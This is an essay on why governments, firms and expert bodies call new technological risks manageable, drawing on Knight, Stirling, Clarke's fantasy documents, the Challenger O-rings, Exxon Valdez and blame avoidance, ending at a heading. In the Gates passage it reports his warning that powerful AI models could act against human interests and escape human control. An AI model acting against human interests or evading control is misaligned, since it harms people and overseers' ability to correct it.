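# Why institutions describe new technological risks as already manageable

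## What does it mean to call a new risk manageable?

When people fear a new technology, the governments, companies and expert bodies responsible for it often say publicly that the danger is real but that existing laws, plans or expertise are enough to keep it within bounds. Institutions said some version of this about early genetic engineering, nanotechnology and the commercial internet. Some companies and governments now say it about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

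Calling a new risk manageable is a claim of control, a public statement by an institution that existing rules, plans or expertise are enough to keep the risk acceptable. Many such claims are sound. Airlines in effect make one whenever they sell a ticket, and their safety record supports it. Other claims are closer to hopes, and you can rarely tell from the wording. Telling them apart requires some vocabulary, because people use the word "risk" for several different states of knowledge.

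### Hazard, risk, uncertainty and ignorance

A hazard is something that could cause harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. An ordinary refrigerator contains several hazards, such as wiring that can overheat and coolant gas that can leak.

A risk is a possible harm whose likelihood and size someone can estimate with some confidence. Refrigerators have been in millions of kitchens for decades, and fire services record what starts fires, so an insurer can estimate how often a familiar model catches fire.

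Suppose a manufacturer now fills a new model with a coolant that catches fire more easily. The engineers know what could go wrong, but nobody has run thousands of these machines in real kitchens for ten years, so nobody can say with confidence how often it will. This is called uncertainty, which means that people know the possible harms but cannot put a reliable likelihood on them.

Ignorance means that nobody has thought of some of the possible harms. For example, manufacturers for decades filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that seemed inert and benign. CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer, a harm that nobody testing refrigerators for kitchen safety would have looked for.

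The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the American economist Frank Knight, who wanted to explain why businesses make profits. People used "risk" both for quantities they could measure and for things they could not, so in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) Knight kept "risk" for the measurable kind and called the rest "uncertainty." He argued that a business that knows the odds can plan around them, so competition should eliminate any profit from facing them. Lasting profit must therefore come from what nobody can measure. The same reasoning applies to claims that a new risk is manageable, since managing a risk largely means planning around known odds.

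Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, later expanded Knight's pair into a scheme of four. He explains in *Politics in the language of uncertainty* that calculating a risk requires knowing what could happen and how likely each outcome is. He calls the problem uncertainty if only the likelihoods are in doubt, ambiguity if people disagree about which outcomes matter or what counts as harm, and ignorance if both the possible outcomes and their likelihoods are in doubt. The refrigerator would be a case of ambiguity if the buyer worried about kitchen fires and the recycler worried about what leaks out during crushing, because they could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the refrigerator is safe.

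Ambiguity has undermined real decisions. In Scoones and Stirling's *The Politics of Uncertainty* (2020), Patrick van Zwanenberg describes how Britain in the 1990s approved a genetically engineered oilseed rape that tolerated weedkiller. Denmark and Austria objected that farmers might end up spraying more. British regulators had accepted that this could happen but set it aside because they considered spraying a matter of farm management, not a direct effect of the plant. Denmark drew its drinking water from the ground and was trying to keep farm chemicals out of it. Further measurement would not have settled whether the approval decision should take spraying into account.

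Not everyone thinks the distinction between risk and uncertainty is worth keeping. According to *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*, the sociologist Ulrich Beck used the two words interchangeably. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* describes the philosopher Dominic Roser's argument against the distinction. He argues that policymakers can almost always assign an outcome some probability, if only a subjective one. If a shaky probability is the best available, he thinks they should use it, and they are then dealing with risk.

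That seems right as advice to someone who has to decide. It works less well for judging a claim of control, because the speaker wants other people to rely on the number, and they need to know whether it comes from counted events or from somebody's judgement. The line is also less clear in practice than in the definitions. Wardman and Mythen (2016), in *Risk Communication*, observe that people outside highly prescribed settings rarely know all the outcomes and odds, so most real cases mix the two. *AI under great uncertainty* puts public decisions about AI well towards the uncertain end.

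The calculated risk of a nuclear accident has been far lower than the observed rate. According to Stirling, the models that regulators used for years implied that a given reactor would release a large amount of radioactivity less than once in a million years. After Chernobyl in 1986 and three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, the observed average was more than one such release per 4,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). With roughly 400 reactors in the world, that is about one serious release every ten years.

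The comparison is crude because three of the four meltdowns had a single cause and a worldwide average combines very different reactor designs. But counting Fukushima as one event only halves the rate, which is still more than a hundred times the modelled rate. The modellers could add up only the failures they had included, and a reader could not tell from the final figure what they had left out.

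### The claim of control and its five forms

A manufacturer makes a claim of control when it says that its new coolant burns, but that sealed pipes keep it away from sparks. If it insists instead that the coolant cannot burn, it is denying the hazard.

People can also name a hazard without claiming to control it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the United Nations in September 2026 that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). In that remark, he did not say whether anyone is managing it well.

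Assurances at the other end have good evidence behind them. Stirling's *Keep it complex* (2010) lists some areas where calculated risks can be trustworthy: consumer products in normal use, road and airline safety statistics, and the spread of familiar diseases. In all of these, events are frequent, records are long and conditions change slowly. Stirling warns that surprises happen even there. A new technology has no long record almost by definition, so anyone vouching for its safety has to rely on tests, small trials or comparisons with older technologies.

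Claims of control tend to take one of five forms, and institutions often combine them:

- Existing law covers it. A ministry answers worries about the new coolant by pointing out that the law on electrical goods already applies to refrigerators.
- The experts have it in hand. During the crisis over BSE ("mad cow disease"), ministers and officials used science as political cover, in van Zwanenberg's account, and glossed over deep uncertainty about whether the disease could pass to humans.
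- A plan exists. An oil company answers fears of a large spill by producing its spill-response plan; the sociologist Lee Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents" when nobody has shown that they could work.
- It resembles a risk we already handle. In 2023 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, compared AI to the motor car, which societies had dealt with through speed limits, licences and safety standards.
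- It is serious, but we are the ones who can handle it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that he was "very confident" that his company and its industry could develop AI safely, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026).

None of these arguments is bad in itself. Existing law sometimes covers a new product, and the people who build a technology often understand it best. But each argument leaves a gap. For example, a law that applies to refrigerators can lack a test for flammable coolants.

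### Four questions to ask of a claim

Four questions help show whether a claim that a risk is manageable is supported. Which hazard does the speaker name? What evidence shows that the controls work? Who has checked that evidence independently? Who could stop the activity if something went wrong?

The Gates example shows why the question about the hazard is useful. In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, Gates discussed deepfakes, cyberattacks, lost jobs, biased or false output and cheating at school. He explicitly left aside AI able to learn any subject or task, and what might happen if such a system set its own goals. The headline of Kelly's CNN report on the post, *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can’t handle*, omits that limit.

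Three years later, in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), Gates warned that more powerful models could act against human interests and that "we could lose control". Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* reproduced the passage. He also told Axios that there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course, as Fried (2026) reported in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*. His tone had changed, but the loss of control he feared in 2026 belonged to the subject he had put off in 2023, so the later warning does not by itself refute the earlier post. What Gates argued in 2023 did not support reading that post's title as a verdict on AI in general.

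The usual mistake with evidence is to treat a failure to find harm as proof of safety. As Stirling notes, absence of evidence of harm is not evidence of absence of harm. One example is European regulators' assessment of maize genetically engineered to make its own insecticide. Early studies checked whether the toxin directly harmed useful insects and found no additional harm. University researchers later tested for indirect harm by raising caterpillars on the maize and feeding them to the larvae of lacewings, which prey on pests. A significant number of the larvae died. British advisers replied, fairly, that larvae in a real field would have a more varied diet. But critics noticed that the advisers raised this objection almost exclusively against studies that had found harm, and accepted laboratory studies that found none as evidence of what would happen in the field.

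Only researchers outside the regulatory system tried the longer route, which is one reason for independent checking. A second reason is that careful experts can reach very different answers from different assumptions. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny margins of error or none, yet the studies' results differed by several orders of magnitude, enough to support almost any ranking of the technologies. A precise figure from one body is therefore weak evidence until someone with different assumptions, and preferably different interests, has tried to reproduce it.

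The power to stop using a technology matters most when its possible harms are unknown. Nobody can test for a harm that nobody has imagined, so protection depends on noticing trouble early and being able to withdraw the technology. European governments acted on this idea after the disputes of the 1990s over engineered crops. Legislation that came into force in 2001 required companies to monitor these crops after approval and producers to make the resulting food traceable, so that authorities could pull it from sale if a new danger appeared.

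These questions are narrower than some others in the field. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society at Harvard, asks whether policymakers have framed the problem properly, who is vulnerable, how gains and losses are distributed, and how people can learn from failure, as Leigh Johnson recounts in *The Politics of Uncertainty*. A technology could pass all four tests of control and still do badly on Jasanoff's questions, for example if it imposes a small, well-measured risk on people who get nothing in return.

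An invented case shows how the four questions work together. A water company wants to line its old pipes with a new coating that stops bacteria from growing. Residents ask whether the coating could shed into their water. The company replies that national drinking-water standards already apply and that none of the 300 samples it tested were over the limit.

The standards set a limit for the coating's main ingredient but none for the substances it breaks down into, so the company has addressed only part of the hazard. The 300 clean samples make a failure rate well above 1 per cent unlikely, but they do not rule out lower rates. If 1 per cent of samples were over the limit, 300 clean ones in a row would still occur about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The company also took every sample in winter, and the results may differ in warm water. The coating's maker ran the tests, and the regulator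 read the report without repeating them. Engineers can stop the flow in minutes by closing a valve, but they can remove the coating only by replacing the pipe.

The company has decent support for a claim about one ingredient in cold water, but very little for the broader claim it made. The coating may still be harmless, since the questions measure only how much support a claim has when someone makes it, and an unsupported claim can turn out to be true. The company could strengthen its case fairly cheaply by testing again in August, sending samples to an outside laboratory and lining one district before the rest.

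### What "systematically" commits the thesis to

The thesis that institutions systematically describe new risks as manageable still has to be tested, and "systematically" is the hardest part to test. The word means that institutions regularly claim that new risks are under control, across different technologies and countries, and that they do so when the evidence is thin as well as when it is strong.

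A few striking cases cannot show that institutions tend to describe new risks as manageable, because people remember assurances that came before a disaster more readily than those that proved correct. Institutions sometimes exaggerate risks too. Wardman and Mythen describe counter-terrorism officials who treat remote worst cases as likely, and they cite former US vice-president Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine", under which even a tiny chance of an attack called for action. Amodei's warning to the United Nations also fits the thesis badly. A fair count would have to cover every occasion on which an institution faced public fear of a new technology, including those when it raised the alarm itself, asked for new rules or admitted that it did not know.

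## Why do organisations promise control they have not tested?

If institutions regularly claim more control than they have shown, something in how they work must cause it. The sociologists who have studied the records of failed organisations mostly describe people who believed their own assurances or never had a reason to examine them, though lying is sometimes the explanation.

### Plans for disasters nobody has practised

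Lee Clarke uses the phrase "fantasy documents" for plans that nobody has shown could work. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he recalls first using it in 1989, while talking to a former oil worker in an Anchorage bar. He had just learned that Valdez, the small Alaskan town where the trans-Alaska pipeline ends, had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. *Mission Improbable* (Clarke, 2001) later applied the phrase to plans for reactor meltdowns, giant oil spills and nuclear war.

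Such a plan usually begins when a regulator, court or council asks what will happen if the worst occurs. It may not let a project go ahead without an answer. "We could not cope" might be the honest answer, but it would help the project's opponents, and Clarke told Grist in 2010 that no oil executive or regulator could go on television and say it. Guillén (2001) explains in a review of Clarke's book that these plans come out of arguments among companies, regulators, local governments, courts, consultants and protest groups.

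The planners then have to write about an event they have never seen, so they liken it to one they have. Guillén describes how electricity companies planned for nuclear accidents with methods that had worked for storms. Oil companies knew how to clean up small spills in sheltered water, and applied the same assumptions to big ones. The planners turn an uncertain event into a calculable risk, at least on paper, by borrowing the missing figures from familiar events.

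Finally, the plan goes mainly to people who will never carry it out. A licensing official can check that it lists every agency and telephone number, but can hardly check whether the equipment would work in a gale. The official's approval then becomes another reason to believe that the risk is under control.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, near New York City, shows how far an organisation can stretch a comparison with a familiar risk. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, American regulators required an emergency plan for the people living around a nuclear plant before licensing it for full power. Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part. The company that owned the plant then wrote its own plan, which relied on its own employees. In Guillén's summary, Clarke argues that moving hundreds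 of thousands of people out of a place like Long Island takes a long time even if they stay calm, and that emergency workers may go home to their families instead of staying at their posts. Experience with storms helps little with either problem, since people usually see a storm coming and have longer to leave.

The plant closed without ever operating commercially, so nobody had to use the plan, but critics could examine the experience behind it. Clarke and Perrow, in a study of Shoreham, conclude that organisations write such plans from little or no experience and use them to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and others. According to *Charles Perrow CV*, Perrow, a sociologist, consulted and testified in 1986 for the Suffolk County Legislature, which was trying to stop the plant from opening. His involvement does not make the study wrong, but it is a reason to look for a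 case in which the disaster happened.

Alyeska, the consortium of seven oil companies that ran the Alaska pipeline, had a 248-page plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound. State regulators had insisted that it include a spill of 200,000 barrels. Alyeska covered this in two pages and called such a spill "highly unlikely". Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* lists the planners' assumptions: calm seas, a wind of five knots, good visibility, flawless communications and perfect co-operation among agencies. They expected equipment to arrive within five hours, and crews to recover half the oil at sea and another 15 per cent from the shore. Most of the rest would evaporate or disperse, leaving about 5 per cent in the environment.

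On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound and lost about 260,000 barrels of oil. For the first two days the weather was about as good as the planners had assumed. But Alyeska had unloaded the floating barriers, called booms, from its only response barge, and reloading them took ten hours. Its full emergency crew took at least 14 hours to arrive, and putting a boom around the ship took another 21 hours. Responders had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, but needed nearly 500,000. On the third day, winds of 70 miles an hour made it too dangerous to work near the ship.

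Clarke thinks the plan was hopeless because the slick was too big for the best equipment in existence, though many people in Alaska concluded that the responders had botched a sound plan. Alyeska had promised to recover 50 per cent of the oil at sea. Years later Clarke proposed counting a recovery of 20 per cent as a success, and wrote that no response to a spill on open water had ever succeeded.

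Realistic planning costs money, and Clarke agrees that greed played a part, but he does not think greed alone explains it, because people with no profit at stake also went along. The state's environmental agency approved Alyeska's plan and wrote none of its own, and the Coast Guard had cut back its ability to track ships near Valdez. Clarke's explanation is a "disqualification heuristic", a habit of discounting bad news and giving weight to good news. The pipeline had run for 12 years without a catastrophe, and people took this as proof that the whole system was safe. A Coast Guard vice-admiral said "That's impossible" when he heard about the grounding.

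Some people did know that their plans were unrealistic. Clarke told Grist about a conference of regulators and industry staff where his talk on fantasy documents had gone down badly. Afterwards a man approached him and quietly agreed, but said people in the business "kind of have to pretend" they could deal with a big spill. So a fantasy document can come from sincere people or cynical ones, and an outsider cannot tell which from reading it.

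Clarke chose cases that illustrate his idea, so they do not show how common fantasy documents are. He also gives counterexamples, including nuclear operators and airline pilots, who train in simulators, and the chemical industry, which he thinks generally plans well. A plan is not a fantasy if the people who would carry it out have practised it in bad conditions and changed it when it failed.

A more general reply is that even a poor plan builds capacity. Somebody has to buy the equipment, and people in different agencies learn whom to call. Guillén notes that Clarke himself describes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm. Some of this worked in Alaska too. A state official who boarded the tanker knew that Alyeska was responsible for the first response and telephoned its president. The president allegedly found the news unbelievable and went back to sleep.

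But an organisation can lose the capacity to carry out a plan while the plan stays in place. Alyeska once had a team dedicated to preparing for and responding to spills, but in the early 1980s it gave the team's members other main duties. Its plan still committed it to protecting Sawmill Bay, the site of an important salmon hatchery, within six hours of even a small spill. For days after the accident, no major organisation did so. Local fishers had boats and people but no official plan. They pooled their money, bought booms from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay.

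Guillén complains that Clarke wavers over whether fantasy documents do nothing or make matters worse. He suspects they make matters worse, because people who believe they have a good plan become less careful about prevention. Alyeska's decision to thin out its team fits that explanation, although a long run without a big spill could have led to the same cut without a plan. Either way, the equipment in stock and the staff on duty are better guides to capacity than the length of a plan.

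### How damage to the Space Shuttle became acceptable

Alyeska had no experience of a huge spill in the Sound, but NASA, the American space agency, had plenty of experience with the part whose failure destroyed the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, and it gained more on nearly every flight.

The company Morton Thiokol built the Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Rubber O-rings, a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the joints. Each joint had a main ring and a backup, and the designers did not expect hot gas to touch either. On 28 January 1986, gas burned through a joint and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed what NASA and Thiokol had known.

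| When | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–79 | In a pressure test, a joint opened when it should have closed. NASA engineers called the design unacceptable. | Thiokol doubted that the problem was serious. The design stayed. |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas ate 0.053 inches into a main ring. | Managers did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight. |
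| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests showed that the backup ring might not seal. | NASA listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, then waived its own rule requiring a backup. |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged two main rings on one flight. | Thiokol calculated that damage could not exceed 0.090 inches, and that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095. Flights continued. |
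| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, 53°F (12°C), gas got past main rings and heated a backup ring. | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". |
| April to July 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Its backup was damaged too. | NASA's booster manager imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each later flight. |

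In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a cycle at NASA that repeated for years, which she calls the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage and treated it as a sign of increased risk. They analysed it, fixed a local cause and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. The next time, they compared the new damage with the damage they had already accepted, although the original design had allowed for none. Each step looked reasonable by itself. During the inquiry, a commissioner suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, that the standard for flying had loosened as the damage grew. Mulloy agreed that it had in cases where the main ring had failed to seal.

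The safety margin in 1984 was the gap between 0.090 and 0.095 inches, or about 5 per cent. A year later a ring lost nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inches. According to Mulloy, the calculation had covered only rings that sealed first and then suffered damage, and this one had never sealed. NASA blamed a leak test that had been too weak to catch the bad ring, and raised the test pressure. But stronger tests blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, letting in jets of hot gas. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints went up in stages, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then 88. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the Commission they had known about this side effect.

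NASA had several layers of review to catch such mistakes. Vaughan attributes their failure to what she calls structural secrecy, meaning that the ordinary structure of a large organisation hides information even when nobody intends to. The Shuttle had 60 million parts. Reviewers could not study each one, so they relied on briefings from the engineers and managers who worked on it, and could challenge only what they were told. At the top-level review in February 1985, the only reference to the damaged seals described them as acceptable, partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had officially stopped counting on the backup ring more than two years earlier.

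On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting because of the cold. NASA's managers found errors in their hastily assembled charts and challenged them harshly. Thiokol's managers then left the conference call with their engineers, overruled them and returned with a recommendation to launch. The participants had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, and found no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, and on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. The joint temperature the next morning was 31°F (−1°C).

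Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. For a failure of the main engines alone, NASA's management again gave 1 in 100,000, the agency's engineers at Marshall 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at the company that made the engines gave 1 in 10,000, so optimism was not confined to managers.

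Past success encouraged the low figures, but it was weak evidence for them. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight. If the true chance of disaster had been 1 in 100, the first 24 flights would still all have been safe almost four times out of five (0.99^24 ≈ 0.79). Even at 1 in 10, this would have happened about 8 per cent of the time. NASA eventually lost two vehicles in 135 missions, or about one every 70 missions. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

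Feynman also objected to the way officials used the term "safety factor". In one case, gas had burned a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. He compared it to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. Nobody designed the beam to crack, so the crack shows that engineers do not understand the bridge, however much of the beam is intact. He found a similar loosening of standards in the main engines. American aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition none had failed.

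People still disagree about whether any of this involved bad faith. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that she first took the disaster for a typical case of misconduct by calculating managers, but the documents convinced her that it came from mistake. In her reading, managers whom the Commission had accused of breaking rules had followed them. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall centre, the Commission held that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials. Feynman left the motive open and wrote only that NASA's management had exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy".

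The evidence that most people were sincere is fairly good. By Vaughan's account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting further damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. But there had been warnings. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to the company's vice-president for engineering that a similar failure in another type of joint could kill people. In October a colleague began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" Memos like these look damning afterwards, but Marcus and Nichols (1999) caution in *On the Edge* that victims' lawyers always find some warning that people did not fully heed. The gradual lowering of standards is better evidence than any memo, because NASA recorded each step at the time.

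Vaughan's account would be weaker if NASA had usually gone back to the original standard after a surprise, or if managers had privately expected the joint to fail. The loss of the Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 seems to support the account, since NASA had come to accept foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the wing. But according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the official accident report that drew the parallel, so the two cases are less independent than they look.

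### Risk management for an audience

Many organisations have risk officers, risk registers and risk committees. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argues that much of this exists to earn legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept an organisation as properly run. Grassin-Drake (2016) explains the reasoning in *Risk Management Unveiling and Taming Danger*. The public expects organisations to prevent harm, but nobody can see or measure a disaster that did not occur. Outsiders therefore judge what they can see, such as procedures, ratings and signatures, and organisations produce more of those.

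A hospital might change "failure of backup generator" from red to green in its risk register once someone files a maintenance policy. The new rating accurately reflects the paperwork, but an inspector can't tell from it whether the generator starts. Any document written partly for outsiders can have the same problem, including safety cases and the safety frameworks that AI companies publish.

This can happen without anyone in the hospital lying, and the staff may well be proud of their register. Grassin-Drake tested the idea by interviewing senior risk managers, executives and board members in banking, manufacturing, pharmaceuticals, technology, retail and education. The interviewees used audit routines mostly to assess, reassess and report risks they already knew about. To find new risks, they questioned colleagues informally, offered other points of view and challenged the usual way of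 doing things, and they saw this as the real substance of their job.

This is evidence against the strongest version of Power's argument, in which risk management is mere ceremony. The evidence is limited, however, because the interviewees were describing their own work, and few people would call their own work a ritual. A list of the projects that a risk department had delayed, changed or stopped would be better evidence, because an effective department and a ceremonial one can otherwise produce the same paperwork.

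Ulrich Beck argued more broadly that modern societies produce hazards their institutions cannot handle, and that those institutions divide responsibility so thoroughly that nobody answers for the result. He called this organised irresponsibility. For example, ten factories might each discharge less than the legal limit into a river. If people downstream fall ill and a court asks them to prove which factory caused it, they cannot, so no factory is held responsible, and neither is the regulator who set the limits.

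Hardy and Maguire's *Organizing Risk* draws on Beck to describe how organisations turn unpredictable and uncontrollable hazards into risks that seem knowable and manageable. Different people assess a risk, manage it, create it, bear it and judge it afterwards. This separation helps prevent companies from judging themselves, but control of the risk can fail even when each group does its job properly. In Alaska, at least five contingency plans covered Prince William Sound, from the national plan down to Alyeska's, but no agency had seriously worked through how to handle a bad spill in bad weather.

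Beck designed his account to hold without bad faith, because conscientious officials following proper procedures together produce the irresponsibility. Its weakness is that it fits almost any disaster after the fact. It is also less convincing when someone does end up paying. Hardy and Maguire cite an estimate of $120 billion for the compensation and decontamination costs facing TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima nuclear plant and had not considered a tsunami a significant risk to it. A follower of Beck could fairly reply that a bill after the meltdown does not make up for having no one whose job was to prevent it, but this reply concedes that responsibility did not vanish.

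### Organisations that do keep dangerous systems under control

Perrow argued in the 1980s that some accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable. He thought no management would prevent every disaster in a system whose parts interact in complicated ways and where one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied by studying organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, that ran dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations.

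The researchers found some common habits. Managers stay close to daily operations, and the formal hierarchy can give way when someone lower down knows more. Staff treat small faults as warnings of large ones and distrust simple explanations. NASA did almost the opposite with the O-rings, since each analysis that explained the damage made later damage less alarming. Like the organisations the researchers studied, airlines take warnings seriously. Clarke points out that American pilots can report dangerous situations anonymously and without fear of punishment, and that air safety inspectors welcome even inaccurate reports because they may reveal a fault nobody has thought of.

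So some organisations do control dangerous systems, and their claims of control deserve more trust than Alyeska's did. But the researchers chose these organisations for their good records, and a good record can be partly luck, as NASA's was for 24 flights. Outward signs of reliability can also mislead, because NASA had some of them. Before each launch, people outside the booster team tried aggressively to find flaws in its analysis, and Vaughan describes a strong tradition of technical rigour left over from the Moon landings.

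The methods are also hard to copy. Grassin-Drake notes that many of the organisations studied were public bodies with a single mission, for which safety was essential. Constant alertness is expensive, and it may not work if only one department practises it. An organisation that keeps questioning its own procedures can also seem less orderly to outsiders than one that follows them. Air traffic controllers and carrier crews do the same dangerous thing many times a day, so they tend to find out quickly when they are wrong about their own competence. People in charge of a new technology, or of a plan for an event that happens once in a generation, may take decades to find out.

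## Why do officials and expert advisers prefer to reassure?

Ministers and senior civil servants run organisations with the same habits as NASA and Alyeska. They also answer to parliaments, newspapers and voters, who can punish a frightening statement as readily as a disaster. The scientists who advise them also have reputations to protect.

### Avoiding blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters have a "negativity bias" and react more strongly to actual or potential losses than to gains. Voters may give little thanks to a minister who saves every household £50 a year, but they will complain about one who costs them £50.

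Experiments support the premise. Munis and Ashton found that people needed less negative than positive information to reach a judgement, and were quicker to punish politicians for bad behaviour than to reward them for good. The bias was usually stronger against politicians from the other party, so a minister who makes a mistake can expect the harshest judgement from the other party's supporters. People may not vote the way they react in an experiment, but the bias can still influence politicians who believe that voters behave this way.

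According to Weaver, politicians therefore keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to someone else, or switch to the popular side once it is clear which side that is. They may even give up a power that could win them credit. For example, a finance minister who ties pensions to inflation by a formula can no longer announce a generous rise, but avoids blame for a small one.

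The British political scientist Christopher Hood sorted tactics for avoiding blame into arguments, choices about who is responsible, and choices of procedure. A minister facing a new risk can use all three by saying that current rules are adequate, appointing a committee of scientists, and following its advice to the letter, though a conscientious minister might do the same.

Fear of blame can also lead officials to play up a risk. Lodge, in *The Public Management of Risk*, describes regulators choosing between false positives (acting against a danger that isn't there) and false negatives (missing one that is). His examples include airport security, where the choice is between long queues and a greater chance of an attack. Governments usually accept the queues. An attack would be sudden, and everyone would know whom to blame. Officials therefore play up terrorism for the same reason they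 play down slow hazards.

### How a short term in office changes the choice

Suppose an official learns that a new product may be dangerous, and can either warn the public or reassure it. Suppose also that warning is certain to do the official 10 units of damage, through angry companies, lost sales, and ridicule if nothing happens. Reassuring does the official no damage unless the harm occurs, in which case it does 100 units. The average damage from reassuring is therefore the chance of harm multiplied by 100, and warning is better for the official only if that chance is above 10 per cent.

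Suppose the chance of harm is about 1.2 per cent a year.

| Period for which the official expects blame | Chance of harm | Average cost of reassuring | Cost of warning | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About four years in office | 5% | 5 | 10 | Reassure |
| About nine years | 10% | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| Thirty years | 30% | 30 | 10 | Warn |

The product's danger and the official's evidence are the same in every row, and only the time horizon differs. The people who use the product may live with it for thirty years, so the last row describes their position better than the first.

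If the official can shift three-quarters of the blame onto an expert committee, the official's penalty for harm falls to 25. The average penalty for reassuring is then 7.5 even over thirty years, so an official with a very long horizon would also reassure. If the penalty for warning were only 4, the official with four years in office would warn.

The example leaves out conscience, and plenty of officials do warn even though it hurts them. It also assumes that an official who warns loses the same amount whether or not the harm follows. In practice, an official who turns out to be right may get some of the 10 back, but it may take years to find out who was right, and by then the official may have lost the job.

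Edwina Currie, a junior health minister in Britain, resigned within two weeks of saying on television in December 1988 that most of the country's egg production was affected by salmonella. Egg sales had collapsed and farmers were furious. She had greatly overstated the number of infected eggs, but salmonella in eggs was a real and growing problem.

### Agencies with two missions

Some agencies have to promote an industry and police it at the same time. The US Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974. The US Minerals Management Service collected the government's income from offshore oil and enforced safety on the rigs, until the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 led to its abolition. In Britain, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) was responsible for the prosperity of farmers and the safety of much of what they produced.

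This can affect such an agency's judgement even if nobody there is corrupt. A warning hurts the companies or farmers the agency's staff meet every week, who can complain to the minister by name. The people it would protect are numerous and unorganised, and most will never know they were in danger. In terms of the example, a second mission raises the cost of warning above 10.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the two jobs together. A farm ministry employs vets who may notice a new disease early, and farmers may report a sick animal more readily to an official they know. A separate regulator has to build up that knowledge and may have less influence in government.

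Foreign trade adds to the pressure to reassure, because a warning at home gives other governments a reason to ban the product. France, West Germany and Italy briefly blocked British beef in 1990 over BSE. Governments can also be tempted to present a danger as another country's problem. German authorities told consumers for years that German beef was free of BSE. In November 2000 they confirmed the first case in a cow born in Germany, and within two months the health and agriculture ministers had both resigned.

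### Fear of panic

Officials who hold back bad news often say they want to prevent panic. Clarke, the sociologist who coined "fantasy document", thinks they misunderstand how people behave. People in disasters may risk their own lives to help others. Clarke blames films for the popular image of crowds trampling each other, but says officials spread it too, for instance before 1 January 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the new date and fail.

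In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that elites fear panic, sometimes cause it, and sometimes panic themselves. One of their cases is the anthrax attacks of 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. After the first diagnosis, the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said that it appeared to be an isolated case and mentioned that the patient had drunk from a stream. Five people died, including two who worked at a Washington sorting office that stayed open for six days after a contaminated letter it had handled was opened at the Senate.

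Clarke and Chess describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive", which seems fair, because panic is hard to count when people disagree about what it is. A shopper who gives up beef for a month may look hysterical to a farm minister and sensible to a doctor. Still, if panic is as rare as Clarke says, officials who stay silent to prevent it deprive the public of warnings to avoid something that would probably not happen.

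### What British ministers said about BSE

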